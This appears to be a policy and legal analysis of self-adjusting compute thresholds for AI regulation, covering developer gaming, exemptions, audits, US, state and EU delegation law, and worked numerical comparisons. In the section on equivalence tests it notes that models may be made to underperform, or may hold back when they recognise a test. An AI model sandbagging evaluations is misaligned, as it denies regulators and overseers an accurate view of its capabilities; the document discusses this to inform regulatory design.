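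Underreporting compute partly defeats itself if the index relies on the most efficient models. A developer that trains with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 1.2 × 10^25 may escape the current threshold, but its model will look 1.7 times as efficient as it is. The body will treat the false figure as algorithmic progress and cut the next threshold too far. The developer will then have to hide more compute to stay below it, and honest developers will face the same overly low threshold.

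### Biasing a reference-model threshold

Under the third design, a single developer can keep the threshold too high by withholding a result. Suppose the lowest published compute for matching the reference model M is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company has privately matched M with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Until the company publishes, the threshold is almost twice as high as it should be. The company also knows before anyone else that the threshold could fall, and can start its larger runs before it does. Frequent updates shorten this advantage but make the threshold harder to predict.

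A company that wants a lower threshold can train a model that matches the reference model with less compute, then publish the result. At $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $10 million, and a successful one would lower the threshold from 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Every rival planning a run between those two sizes would then be above the threshold. The threshold would be no less accurate, because the capability does take less compute than people thought. It would be wrong only if the company had understated its compute or trained on the test questions.

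Requiring two independent matches protects the threshold against one false report of this kind, but it also makes withholding results more effective. If the regulator uses the second-lowest figure, it needs results from the two developers with the lowest figures, and either can keep the threshold higher by not publishing.

Developers could also make their models do badly in the regulator's equivalence test. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can design or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks. A small shortfall can be enough. If M scores 130 on the ECI and the margin is 3 points, a model capable of 129 that scores 126 doesn't count as a match. A tester could easily mistake the lower score for the model's real level. By the ECI estimate, 3 points correspond to about a twofold difference in compute.

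A model may score too low even though its developer did nothing wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to tell a test from ordinary use, and such a model might hold back when it recognises a test. The regulator could reject the score without settling who was responsible, but would have to settle that before imposing a fine.

A regulator can cheaply compare official test results with the developer's own marketing. Companies want high public scores because customers choose models partly by them, so a model with high advertised scores and low official ones deserves further investigation. The regulator can also buy access as an ordinary customer and run the test unannounced. However, public tests leak into training data, and secret tests have no advertised scores to compare with. Using both kinds would reveal large discrepancies but roughly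 double the cost of testing.

### Should existing models be exempt?

When the threshold falls, the law must specify whether it covers models already trained. If it does, a developer gains nothing by starting training a month before a cut, because the cut will bring the model under the law anyway. But the law would then also cover old models too weak to have the worrying capability, and a developer that had published such a model's weights could no longer restrict or withdraw them.

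Under the reference-model design, covering old models also gives developers a good reason not to report their results. If the safety factor is below 1, a company that reports matching the reference model with less compute than anyone before lowers the threshold below its own model's compute, and the model comes under the law.

A permanent exemption for any model that started training before the cut solves both problems but rewards early starts. The US truck limits contained the same exemption, which is why people rushed to buy trucks early. Those purchases pushed the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road, which offset some of the damage, and the new trucks eventually wore out. A compute law would lack both benefits, because a new exempt model doesn't retire an old one and model weights don't wear out.

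Erben and colleagues suggest that compute thresholds might fail if developers keep an existing model and improve it with methods that need little compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, below that year's threshold of 3.5 × 10^25, and trains it further with 2 × 10^24 in 2030, when the threshold is 4.4 × 10^24. If the law counts only the new compute, the improved model remains exempt. If it adds the two runs, the total is 3.2 × 10^25 and the law covers the model. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so further training of this size would not have qualified.

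Adding the runs' compute together closes the gap, but a developer could then lose its exemption by fixing a fault, so it might leave the fault unfixed. The law could ignore further training that uses less than some share of the original compute, such as 1 percent, which is 3 × 10^23 FLOP here. It could also test whether the model's behaviour has changed, using the measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, but that takes more work than counting operations.

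Legislators have two intermediate options. One is to let the exemption expire, for example after two years, so that developers gain less by starting early but still have time to prepare. This would eventually bring weak models under the law, though many would be out of use by then. The other is to exempt only models whose training began before the regulator *announced* the new threshold. This works for an index if the regulator publishes the new threshold in November and lowers it in January, because a run that starts in December gets no exemption. It doesn't help with a preset schedule, because all the thresholds became public when the law passed.

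The most workable rule is probably to exempt a model based on the day its training started, limit the exemption to that version, and count the original and additional compute together if the developer trains it further. Lowering the threshold in small steps would then be the main way to discourage developers from starting training early to qualify for the exemption.

### Audits, reports and designation

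None of these rules works if developers can give false figures. To catch companies that under-report a model's compute rather than leave the run undeclared, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report compute calculated in both standard ways, from chips and from parameters. A more than tenfold difference between the two figures would be evidence of a violation. This would catch gross fraud, but a yearly cut on the 8-month schedule lowers the threshold by only a factor of 2.8, so a developer could be well above it and still pass.

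Cloud companies' billing records are a better source because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the size of a run. But large developers often own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company. Erben and colleagues also put about 75 percent of data centres outside Europe, so an EU regulator would need help from other governments.

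Random audits let a regulator examine a few developers thoroughly and still deter the rest. If complying would cost a developer $3 million and the regulator audits one model in ten, the fine for cheating has to exceed $30 million, assuming that audits always detect cheating. If they detect it only half the time, the fine has to exceed $60 million. The Spanish evidence suggests that record-keeping makes audits more effective, since companies avoided the special unit most in industries whose transactions leave a long paper trail. Audits are also intrusive, require skilled staff and create a risk that trade secrets will leak from the regulator's files.

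Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret training runs are very unlikely, because a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is convincing at 10^26 FLOP, but by 2031 the preset schedule would have reached 1.6 × 10^24, and a run of that size costs about $3.3 million at $3 an hour for an H100. Monitoring large clusters also becomes less effective. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but a thousand H100s would finish the 2031 run in about 46 days. As the threshold falls, regulators have to look for smaller runs by more developers, so checks become more expensive under every design.

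A light reporting duty just below the threshold gives developers less reason to stay just under it. BIS took this approach in 2023 when it required notification for the export of certain chips whose performance was just below the restricted level. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor compute use below a threshold for the same purpose. A compute law could require a one-page report from a third of the threshold upwards, which on the 2029 schedule means from 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers might then cluster below the lower line, but they would have less reason to, because they would avoid only a short form. The drawback, as with reports for an index, is more paperwork for small developers.

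As a last resort, a regulator can be given the power to designate models below the threshold, as the EU Commission already can. This limits what developers can gain from any of the three behaviours, because a capable model may come under the law however its developer timed the run, counted the compute or influenced the threshold. The regulator needs some other evidence of the model's capability, such as test scores or a whistleblower's report. Designation also makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applies to them, which is the main advantage of counting operations. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control the very next day'* reported that Raimondo wanted something similar for chips: officials would tell companies which technologies they meant to deny China, and engineers on both sides would work out what that implied.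 Such a rule is hard to design around, but it would also make planning hard for a small developer without lawyers.

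## Whether a self-changing threshold is lawful

If the legislature doesn't write every number into the law, someone else decides after the vote which developers the law covers. Lawyers call this delegation. Constitutions usually give lawmaking to an elected legislature, so courts must decide how much of a rule's content the legislature may leave to others. They look mainly at discretion, meaning how many different answers the person who completes the rule could lawfully give.

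The three designs differ a lot in this respect. The table gives a rough measure, using figures from the earlier worked examples.

| Design | What someone else decides after the vote | How far those choices can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | Nothing, unless a review clause lets officials change the table | Not at all |
| Re-estimated index | Which models and tests count, and how to fill gaps in the data | 2.7-fold in the first year, from the choice between two families of Llama models |
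| Reference-model threshold | What counts as a match, whose compute counts and how large the safety factor is | Almost sevenfold, from the definition of a match alone |

A legislature can change this ranking by how it drafts the statute. A schedule whose review clause lets officials rewrite all the remaining numbers gives them more discretion than an index whose method is set in the statute.

### US federal law: tariffs that followed production costs

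The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but Congress may let officials work out the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. That phrase comes from the Supreme Court's *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the closest precedent for a threshold that follows a measurement.

In the Tariff Act of 1922, Congress set import duties and told the President to raise or lower them until they equalised the cost of producing an article in the United States and in competing countries. The Tariff Commission, an expert body, had to investigate the costs before he could act. Congress had set the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, at 4 cents a pound, according to the lower court's decision, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Hampton v. United States*. The President raised it to 6 cents, and an importer sued. The Supreme Court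 unanimously upheld the increase.

A reference-model threshold works much like the tariff, since in both cases officials measure what it takes to produce a specified thing and change a legal number to match. The Tariff Act also required officials to judge which foreign goods were "like or similar" to American ones. That was easy for a chemical but would be much harder for a language model's abilities. An index is less like the tariff in form, but officials would do the same kind of work.

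The Tariff Act also kept each duty within 50 percent of the rate Congress had chosen, so the President could raise the 4-cent duty no higher than 6 cents. A limit on each cut to a compute threshold is weaker protection, because the cuts compound. With a limit of a factor of 4 per cut, five cuts could lower the threshold about a thousandfold. A floor is closer to the tariff limit. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and can't fall below 10^24, officials can never lower it by more than a factor of 100.

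### FCC v. Consumers' Research

Almost a century later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to a number that changes every three months. Telephone companies must pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue and publishes the result, which was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap.

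Six of the nine justices disagreed. They asked whether Congress had clearly stated the general policy and the limits of the FCC's authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the FCC had followed the law. They answered yes to both, because the FCC could raise only the money "sufficient" for services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. Three parts of their reasoning apply directly to compute thresholds.

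A numerical limit is neither necessary nor enough to guide an agency. The majority imagined a law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would set a limit but give the FCC no guidance. Similarly, a law that let an agency pick any threshold between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP would contain two numbers but give little guidance. A law that told the agency to find the compute needed to match a named model would have no numerical limit but would set a real standard.

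The word "sufficient" also set a minimum and a maximum, because an amount far above what the programmes need is excessive. A court would probably read "the compute needed to match the reference model" in the same way. Officials would then be unable to lower the threshold further as a precaution unless legislators had written a safety factor into the law.

Congress described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should revise as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine the programme as it liked. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a programme defined as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC still had to apply the same criteria each time it revised the service. An agency that replaces benchmarks when they become too easy for models could rely on this answer, as long as the law fixed the purpose of the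 tests.

An index with a stated purpose would therefore almost certainly pass, and so would a reference-model threshold in a law that names the model and explains what a match is for. Even a carelessly drafted law might survive, because the Court has struck down only two federal delegations for lack of guidance, both in 1935, and in each case Congress had given the President almost no standard. But the majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when the power is broader. A threshold that fell from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP would go from affecting a few very rich companies to affecting universities and thousands of firms, so guidance that was adequate at first could seem inadequate after several years of cuts.

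### Judges who want a stricter test

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He objected, among other things, that the companies' rate had grown from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent without any change to the statute. He would have required Congress to set the rate, or perhaps a cap, because he regarded the payments as taxes. A compute threshold isn't a tax, so that rule wouldn't apply to it. But his objection would fit an index closely, because an index that cut the threshold by a factor of 3 each year would lower it 243-fold in five years without a vote.

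Gorsuch had proposed a stricter test for all delegations in his dissent in Gundy v. United States (2019). In that case the Court upheld, by five votes to three, a law that let the Attorney General decide how a duty to register applied to sex offenders whose offences predated it. According to an essay by the law professor John McGinnis, reposted in Brothers Judd Blog's *The Keeping of It* (2026), the dissent's test requires Congress to make the policy decisions and allows the executive to fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule Congress has made.

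A preset schedule passes this test easily. An index probably passes too, because measuring how far the compute needed has fallen is fact-finding, although choosing the benchmarks is less clearly so. A reference-model threshold is the most vulnerable to challenge, because whether a rival that scores 3 points below the reference counts as a match depends on how much risk the law should tolerate, which is a policy decision. If Congress sets the margin itself, officials only have to find facts. Chief Justice Roberts joined the dissent in Gundy but the majority in 2025, so the stricter test doesn't currently have five votes.

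The Court did not return to the subject in June 2026, when it refused without explanation to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to how EPA divides hydrofluorocarbon allowances among companies (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The federal appeals court in Washington had upheld EPA's method in 2025. The refusal sets no precedent, but it is telling that the company challenged the division of allowances, which Congress had left to EPA, and not the percentages that Congress wrote into the schedule.

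Courts can also restrain agencies through the major questions doctrine, which requires unmistakably clear authorization from Congress before an agency may decide matters of vast economic and political significance. According to Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority*, the Supreme Court has generally preferred this doctrine to reviving the older limit on delegation, and used it against EPA's plan for power stations and the cancellation of student loans. An agency with only a general power to oversee AI safety would therefore be unwise to claim that it may cut a statutory threshold a hundredfold. A clause expressly allowing it to lower the threshold would remove most of this risk.

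### Who controls the officials

Legislators who fear political pressure might want an independent agency to maintain the index. The Supreme Court made that independence much harder to secure in Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, when it held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The decision overruled a precedent about 90 years old. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions*, a law firm's summary, describes the ruling as covering commission-style agencies that exercise executive power. On the same day, the Court refused to let the President remove a governor of the Federal Reserve while her case continues, which suggests an exception for the central bank. An AI agency would have trouble claiming that exception because it lacks the Federal Reserve's history.

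It is unclear how far down the executive branch the ruling applies. KPCW's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) quotes a lawyer from a group that supported the President, and the lawyer thinks the ruling covers everyone in the branch. If so, a President who wanted the law to cover fewer models could replace the statisticians who choose the tests.

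The ruling also weakens a legal objection. Justice Kavanaugh had written separately in the FCC case that delegations to independent agencies raise serious questions about the President's powers, according to LexPlug's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a summary for students. Those questions matter less when the President controls the agency. A schedule in a statute avoids the problem because no official has to estimate anything.

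### Making the number and defending the method

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency making a binding rule to publish a proposal, invite comments, explain its final decision and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. If an agency repeated these steps for each new threshold, the delay would make an index much less accurate.

The agency can avoid most of the delay by taking comments on the method once and then only recalculating the threshold. The FCC's regulations, for example, contain a formula, and each quarter the FCC publishes a new percentage that becomes final if the agency makes no change within 14 days. The FTC's yearly adjustment of the merger threshold is simpler because Congress wrote the formula. This shortcut is safer when the formula leaves officials less to decide. If they swapped one set of benchmarks for another during a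 yearly update, a court could reasonably call that a new rule and require comments.

An agency that skips this step may not be able to fix the mistake retroactively, as Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988) shows. In 1981 the US health department changed how it calculated a wage index that limited Medicare payments to hospitals, and a court threw out the change because the department hadn't taken comments. The department reissued it in 1984, with effect back to 1981, and reclaimed money from the hospitals. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress clearly allows it. Without that permission, an agency that finds an error in a compute index may correct the next threshold, but it can't bring last year's models under the law.

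Courts also check whether an agency's method is reasonable. A court rejected EPA's 2012 requirement for cellulosic fuel because EPA had deliberately favoured high forecasts to encourage the industry. The statute required a projection, so EPA had to aim at accuracy. A body that overstated algorithmic progress to cover more models, or understated it to spare startups, would break the law in the same way.

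How much judges defer to the agency depends on what they are reviewing. Until 2024 they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on questions of fact and on choices that Congress has expressly left to the agency. The measured fall in compute is a question of fact, but whether a model "matches" the reference depends partly on what that word means in the statute, so judges are more likely to end up setting the rule under the reference-model design.

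In the FCC case, the majority read every criterion for a subsidised service as mandatory. According to the dissent, the FCC had for years read the statute as requiring it to consider each criterion, but not to find that the service met them all. Suppose a compute law listed ten tests that the agency "shall consider" when it looks for a match. If a court took the majority's approach, a rival would have to equal the reference on all ten. Even an exact copy would almost never do that, so the threshold would probably never fall.

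Evidence is another weak point, since much of it would be confidential. Two U.S. Supreme Court tariff cases give agencies some support. In *Norwegian Nitrogen Products Co. v. United States* (1933), an importer had a statutory right to a public hearing before a cost-based duty increase, but the Court held that this didn't include a right to see a competitor's confidential production costs. In *United States v. George S. Bush & Co., Inc.* (1940), a dispute about Japanese goods, officials had estimated costs from a weighted average of invoice prices over a representative period, and the Court refused to review the President's judgement of the facts.

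Modern agencies can't count on such leniency, because the first case predates the Administrative Procedure Act and the second concerned a decision by the President, whom the Act doesn't cover. Since the 1970s, federal appeals courts have usually expected agencies to disclose the main technical data behind a rule so that people can criticise it. An agency that used secret compute figures would at least have to publish its code, the anonymised data and an explanation of what it withheld. Anonymising the data is harder for a threshold based on one secret reference model than for an index built from hundreds of models.

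A legal challenge may also outlast the number being challenged. The FCC's percentage for early 2022 applied for three months, but the Supreme Court did not rule on it until June 2025. The Court still decided the case because the same dispute would keep coming back. A yearly compute threshold could also expire during a lawsuit, so the law should specify what applies if a court strikes a number down.

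### An index kept by a private institute

The best data on training compute belong to private organisations such as Epoch AI, and a legislature might want to tie the threshold to one of their indices. Federal law allows private organisations to help make rules but not to control them. In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, because they could use that power against their competitors. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins, it upheld a new law that let boards of coal companies only propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

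A private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telephone companies administers the FCC's fund. It estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts, and its figures largely determine what every company pays. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC appoints the administrator's directors, approves its budget, writes the rules it works under and issues the final percentage. The administrator may not make policy and has to ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The challengers objected that the FCC nearly always approves the figures, but the majority replied that this doesn't matter because the figures have no effect until the FCC adopts them.

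An institute could therefore compile the data for a compute index and calculate the result, if an agency adopted the number and could change it. A law that made the institute's published figure binding by itself would resemble the coal law of 1936, especially if AI developers funded the institute. Justice Jackson doubts that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, according to LexPlug, but no other justice joined her opinion.

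### State courts and future versions

Many of the AI laws now in force in the United States are state laws, and some state courts are much stricter. These courts let a legislature adopt an outside standard as it exists on the day of the vote, since legislators can read it, but not versions that someone else writes later.

The best example for an index is a Pennsylvania case. The state's 1996 workers' compensation law told doctors to rate injuries using the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The fourth edition was current when the legislature voted. Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee at work, was rated at 10 percent under the sixth edition, which could have limited how long she drew benefits. In Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (2017), the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature had set no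 standards for the association to follow and the association could change its method as often as it liked. Lawmakers fixed the law in 2018 by naming a specific edition.

Other states apply the rule to federal standards as well. In State v. Dougall (1977), Washington's supreme court rejected a law that made any drug listed by federal officials illegal in the state after 30 days unless a state board objected, because the board's silence wasn't enough to make law. Florida's supreme court held in Freimuth v. State (1972) that legislators may adopt existing federal rules but not future ones. A state threshold that automatically followed a federal compute index would run into the same problem.

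New Mexico's supreme court, by contrast, upheld a similar reference to the medical guide in Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital (1996), partly because the association writes the guide for doctors everywhere and not for the state's benefit system. California's supreme court had already gone further in Kugler v. Yocum (1968). It found no improper delegation in a proposed ordinance that would have tied firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to average pay in the city and county of Los Angeles, because Los Angeles had no reason to set its own wages with Alhambra in mind.

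That reasoning only partly supports an index based on outside data. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish their indices for general readers, much as the medical association publishes its guide. But unlike Los Angeles, the developers whose models go into those indices have a reason to influence the result. Once a law depended on an index, the index's publisher would also face new lobbying.

A private index that updates itself would be at serious legal risk in Pennsylvania, Florida or Washington and would have better prospects in New Mexico or California. Pennsylvania's remedy, naming a fixed edition, works for the index's method but not for the new data it needs to stay current. It is safer for a state agency to review each result and adopt it by its own decision. California's existing statute does not raise this problem, because its yearly review only produces advice and the legislature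 still has to vote.

### The European Union

EU law is more explicit about what powers a legislature may delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets an EU law empower the Commission to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and the essential political choices stay with the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers. The law can let either body revoke the power or block individual Commission decisions, called delegated acts.

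Article 51(3) of the AI Act contains such a power. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024, renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and requires the Commission to consult national experts before it acts. Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, and either can extend that period by another three.

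The Commission can change 10^25 without a new law, but not quickly. Suppose it wanted a yearly index based on data three months old, and the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year. Without a scrutiny period, the threshold would be between 1.3 and 3.9 times too high over the year. With three months of scrutiny, it would be between 1.7 and 5.2 times too high, and with six months, between 2.3 and 6.8 times.

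### A number or a formula?

The Commission can clearly adopt a new number. It is less certain that it could replace the number with a formula, and no court has ruled on this. The Act's wording gives some support for a formula. Article 51(3) refers to the "thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2, and paragraph 1 contains no number, so a threshold in the Act's sense doesn't have to be a number.

The arguments that such a formula would be unlawful are stronger. The Commission may act only "when necessary", which suggests that it must look at the evidence each time. A formula would also avoid the checks in Article 97. Parliament and the Council could block the formula when the Commission first proposed it, but they couldn't block the thresholds it later produced. Even if they revoked the Commission's power, the formula would stay in force, because revocation doesn't affect delegated acts that already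 apply. The threshold must also reflect the state of the art, and the Act defines the capabilities it targets by comparison with the most advanced models, so a formula that kept cutting the threshold would move it away from those models.

A table of dated thresholds falls in between. Parliament and the Council could see every number before they decided whether to object, so the problem with the checks wouldn't arise. The Commission would still have to justify, years ahead, why each number would reflect the state of the art on its date. A table covering one or two years might survive a challenge, but one covering ten probably wouldn't. If the EU wanted to use any of the three designs to track a fixed capability, the sound course would be for Parliament and the Council to amend Article 51 themselves.

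Outside bodies raise a further problem, which the European Court of Justice addressed in a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a fund that evened out scrap prices and calculate what each steel company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make economic policy. It also faulted the High Authority for adopting the bodies' figures without giving adequate reasons.

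The Court relaxed this a little in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because ESMA's discretion had limits that a court could check. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets that national authorities hadn't dealt with, it had to consult other bodies first, and its bans were temporary.

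Under these rulings, the Commission could have an outside institute calculate a fully specified index, since the calculation would leave the institute little discretion. Deciding whether a rival matches a reference model would be harder to delegate, unless the law fixed the tests and the margin. This problem doesn't arise if the Joint Research Centre or the AI Office does the work, because both are part of the Commission.

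### Whether the Commission has used its power

The Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold by late 2026. It was still 10^25 in the July text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's advisory forum and its board of member states both discussed technological developments at their November meetings, but it reports no change to the threshold.

The delay matters more as models pass the threshold, and Bertuzzi wrote in April that observers expected tens of them to do so in the coming months. A government could try to take the Commission to court over the delay. In 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, which a regulation had required it to do by December 2013. Article 51(3) also uses "shall", but it sets no deadline, and the Commission could argue that a change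 wasn't yet necessary.

### Fair notice when the number moves

Even a properly delegated threshold can be unlawful to enforce if developers couldn't have known about it in time. US due process requires a law to give people fair warning of what it demands. Courts require more precision when the penalty is criminal than when it is a civil fine on a business. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty.

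A published number is about as clear as a rule can be, but problems arise when officials change the rules for applying it. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two broadcasters for brief indecency on air, because the FCC had tightened its policy after the programmes went out. A compute regulator could make the same mistake by changing its counting rules after training has begun. The student model in the earlier example, trained on a stronger model's answers, comes to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP if only its own training counts and 8.7 × 10^24 if generating the teacher's answers counts too. The preset schedule sets the 2030 threshold at 4.4 × 10^24, so a regulator that added the teacher's answers to the count partway through training would bring the model under the law without changing the threshold.

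If a law set a reference-model threshold at "the compute now needed to match M" and nobody published a figure, a developer would have to know its rivals' secret methods to tell whether it was breaking the law. A US court could well find such a law too vague to support a penalty. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in 2009 that an EU list of items banned from aircraft cabins couldn't bind the public because the Commission had never published it. Security staff in Vienna had relied on the list in 2005 to stop a passenger named Heinrich from taking tennis rackets on board.

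The fines are large enough for companies to sue over. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the Act face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that relied on the published threshold and the official counting rules would have a good defence against a charge of intent or negligence. In the United States, Bracewell notes, the Supreme Court held in 2026 that the FCC's penalties don't violate the right to a jury trial, which weakens one possible objection to fines imposed by agencies.

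### Drafting that lowers the risk

Under every design, each training run should be subject to the threshold and counting rules in force on the day it starts, and only a number published in the official journal should be binding. The law should also protect a developer that estimated its compute in good faith by the official method, since the two standard calculations can differ by a factor of 2. A clause that keeps the last valid number in force if a court strikes down a new one would prevent a gap.

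For a preset schedule, the main precaution is to put the whole table in the statute. A review clause is the only part likely to attract a challenge. Legislators can make that clause safer by specifying what officials must find before they change a number, in which direction they may move it and how far. A court can check a condition such as "if the measured fall in compute since 2027 differs from the schedule by more than a factor of 3" much more easily than "if circumstances require".

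The statute needs to state the index's purpose, such as keeping the threshold at the capability that 10^26 FLOP produced in January 2027. It should also fix the base date, the update date, a floor and the criteria for choosing tests. The agency can then write the detailed method as a regulation after public comment and keep it unchanged for several years. An official has to adopt each new number in a signed decision with reasons. That would satisfy the federal rule on private bodies and give the index its best chance of being upheld in the stricter states, where an agency's silence may not count as consent. Whoever calculates the figure should have no financial tie to the developers.

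For a reference-model threshold, legislators should settle as much of the policy as they can by naming the exact version of the model, the dangerous capabilities that matter, the margin in points, the safety factor and the treatment of a teacher model's compute. Officials would then test models and count operations, which is close to what the Tariff Commission did with barium dioxide. If the law has to leave a term open, it should expressly let the agency define it, because after Loper Bright judges may otherwise supply their own meaning. A developer whose model the agency treats as a match should be able to contest the finding before the threshold falls, because an error about one model would change other developers' duties.

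## The three designs run on the same figures, and ways to combine them

Suppose the compute needed for the worrying capability is 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027, then falls threefold in 2027, tenfold in 2028 and threefold again in 2029. The constant-capability level is then 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2028, 3.3 × 10^24 at the start of 2029 and 1.1 × 10^24 at the start of 2030.

The preset schedule halves the threshold every 8 months, in yearly steps. The index measures progress perfectly but applies each year's figure a year late, so the January 2028 cut uses the progress of 2026, which is also threefold here. The reference-model threshold always comes from a matching run that took twice the compute the best method would need. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and gives the threshold on each 1 January, with its ratio to the constant-capability level in brackets.

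| Design | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-capability level | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Preset schedule | 3.5 × 10^25 (1.1) | 1.25 × 10^25 (3.8) | 4.4 × 10^24 (4.0) |
| Index, a year late | 3.3 × 10^25 (1.0) | 1.1 × 10^25 (3.3) | 1.1 × 10^24 (1.0) |
| Reference model, k = 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 (2.0) | 6.7 × 10^24 (2.0) | 2.2 × 10^24 (2.0) |
| Reference model, k = 0.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 (1.0) | 3.3 × 10^24 (1.0) | 1.1 × 10^24 (1.0) |

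The index recovers from the tenfold year, though partly by luck, but the schedule never does. The index's ratio on any 1 January equals the past year's progress divided by the progress of 2026, so it is exact only when progress was the same in both years.

All the designs look better on 1 January than later in the year. By 31 December 2028 the level has fallen tenfold while the thresholds have not moved, so the schedule and the index are both about 10 times too high and the reference model with k = 1 is 20 times too high. Taking the geometric mean over every day of 2028 and 2029, the schedule is 4.7 times too high, the index 4.3 and the reference model 4.7, or 2.3 with k = 0.5. With quarterly updates, the reference model would be 3.6 times too high on 31 December 2028 instead of 20.

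### What changes the ranking

When the three designs are compared on their worst 1 January, the reference model with k = 1 is the most accurate (2.0), followed by the index (3.3) and the schedule (4.0). Changing one assumption in any of them is enough to change this ranking.

| Changed assumption | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule halves every 6 months instead of 8 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
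| The index makes no cut in January 2028 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Nobody publishes a cheaper match in 2028 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |

The schedule stays within a factor of 2 on all three dates and does better than the reference model with k = 1 if its halving time is between about 4.8 and 6.1 months. But legislators would have had to guess a halving time in that range in 2026, when the evidence supported anything from 2 to 14 months.

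The index's results depend on how the law treats its first year. Progress in 2026 came before the starting date, so a careful drafter might leave it out and delay the first cut until January 2029, when the figure for 2027 is ready. The index would then be the least accurate of the three designs in 2028 and 2029. Counting the progress of 2026 would allow an earlier cut that stands in for the progress of 2027, but that cut can be too large. If progress in 2026 had been sixfold, the threshold would be half the right level in 2028 and 2030 and 1.7 times too high in 2029.

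If developers publish no new match in 2028, the reference-model threshold stays at 6.7 × 10^25 through the year in which the compute needed falls fastest. A k of 0.5 only reduces the resulting error from a factor of 20 to a factor of 10. If someone publishes a run that does use the minimum compute, a k of 0.5 will set the threshold at half of what it should be.

### What a developer could have known a year ahead

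Under the preset schedule, the developer that plans in January 2028 a 10^25 FLOP run for January 2029 already knows that the run will be below the threshold.

Under the index, the January 2029 cut is based on progress in 2027. If the regulator publishes its figure in March 2028, the developer learns nine months ahead that the threshold will be 1.1 × 10^25 and that its run is still below it. The lag makes the index inaccurate, but it also gives developers this notice. The developer would learn in March 2029 about the tenfold cut due in January 2030.

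Under the reference-model design, the current threshold is 6.7 × 10^25, and a developer that expects another threefold fall would guess that the next one will be 2.2 × 10^25. The threshold instead falls tenfold, to 6.7 × 10^24, so the developer's run is above the threshold even though it is well below the guess.

That run uses three times the compute needed for the worrying capability, so legislators meant the law to cover it. Only the reference-model design covers it, and the developer doesn't expect it to. Accuracy and notice conflict in this example because the tenfold fall happened after the developer had made its plans, and no rule could have given the developer a year's notice of it.

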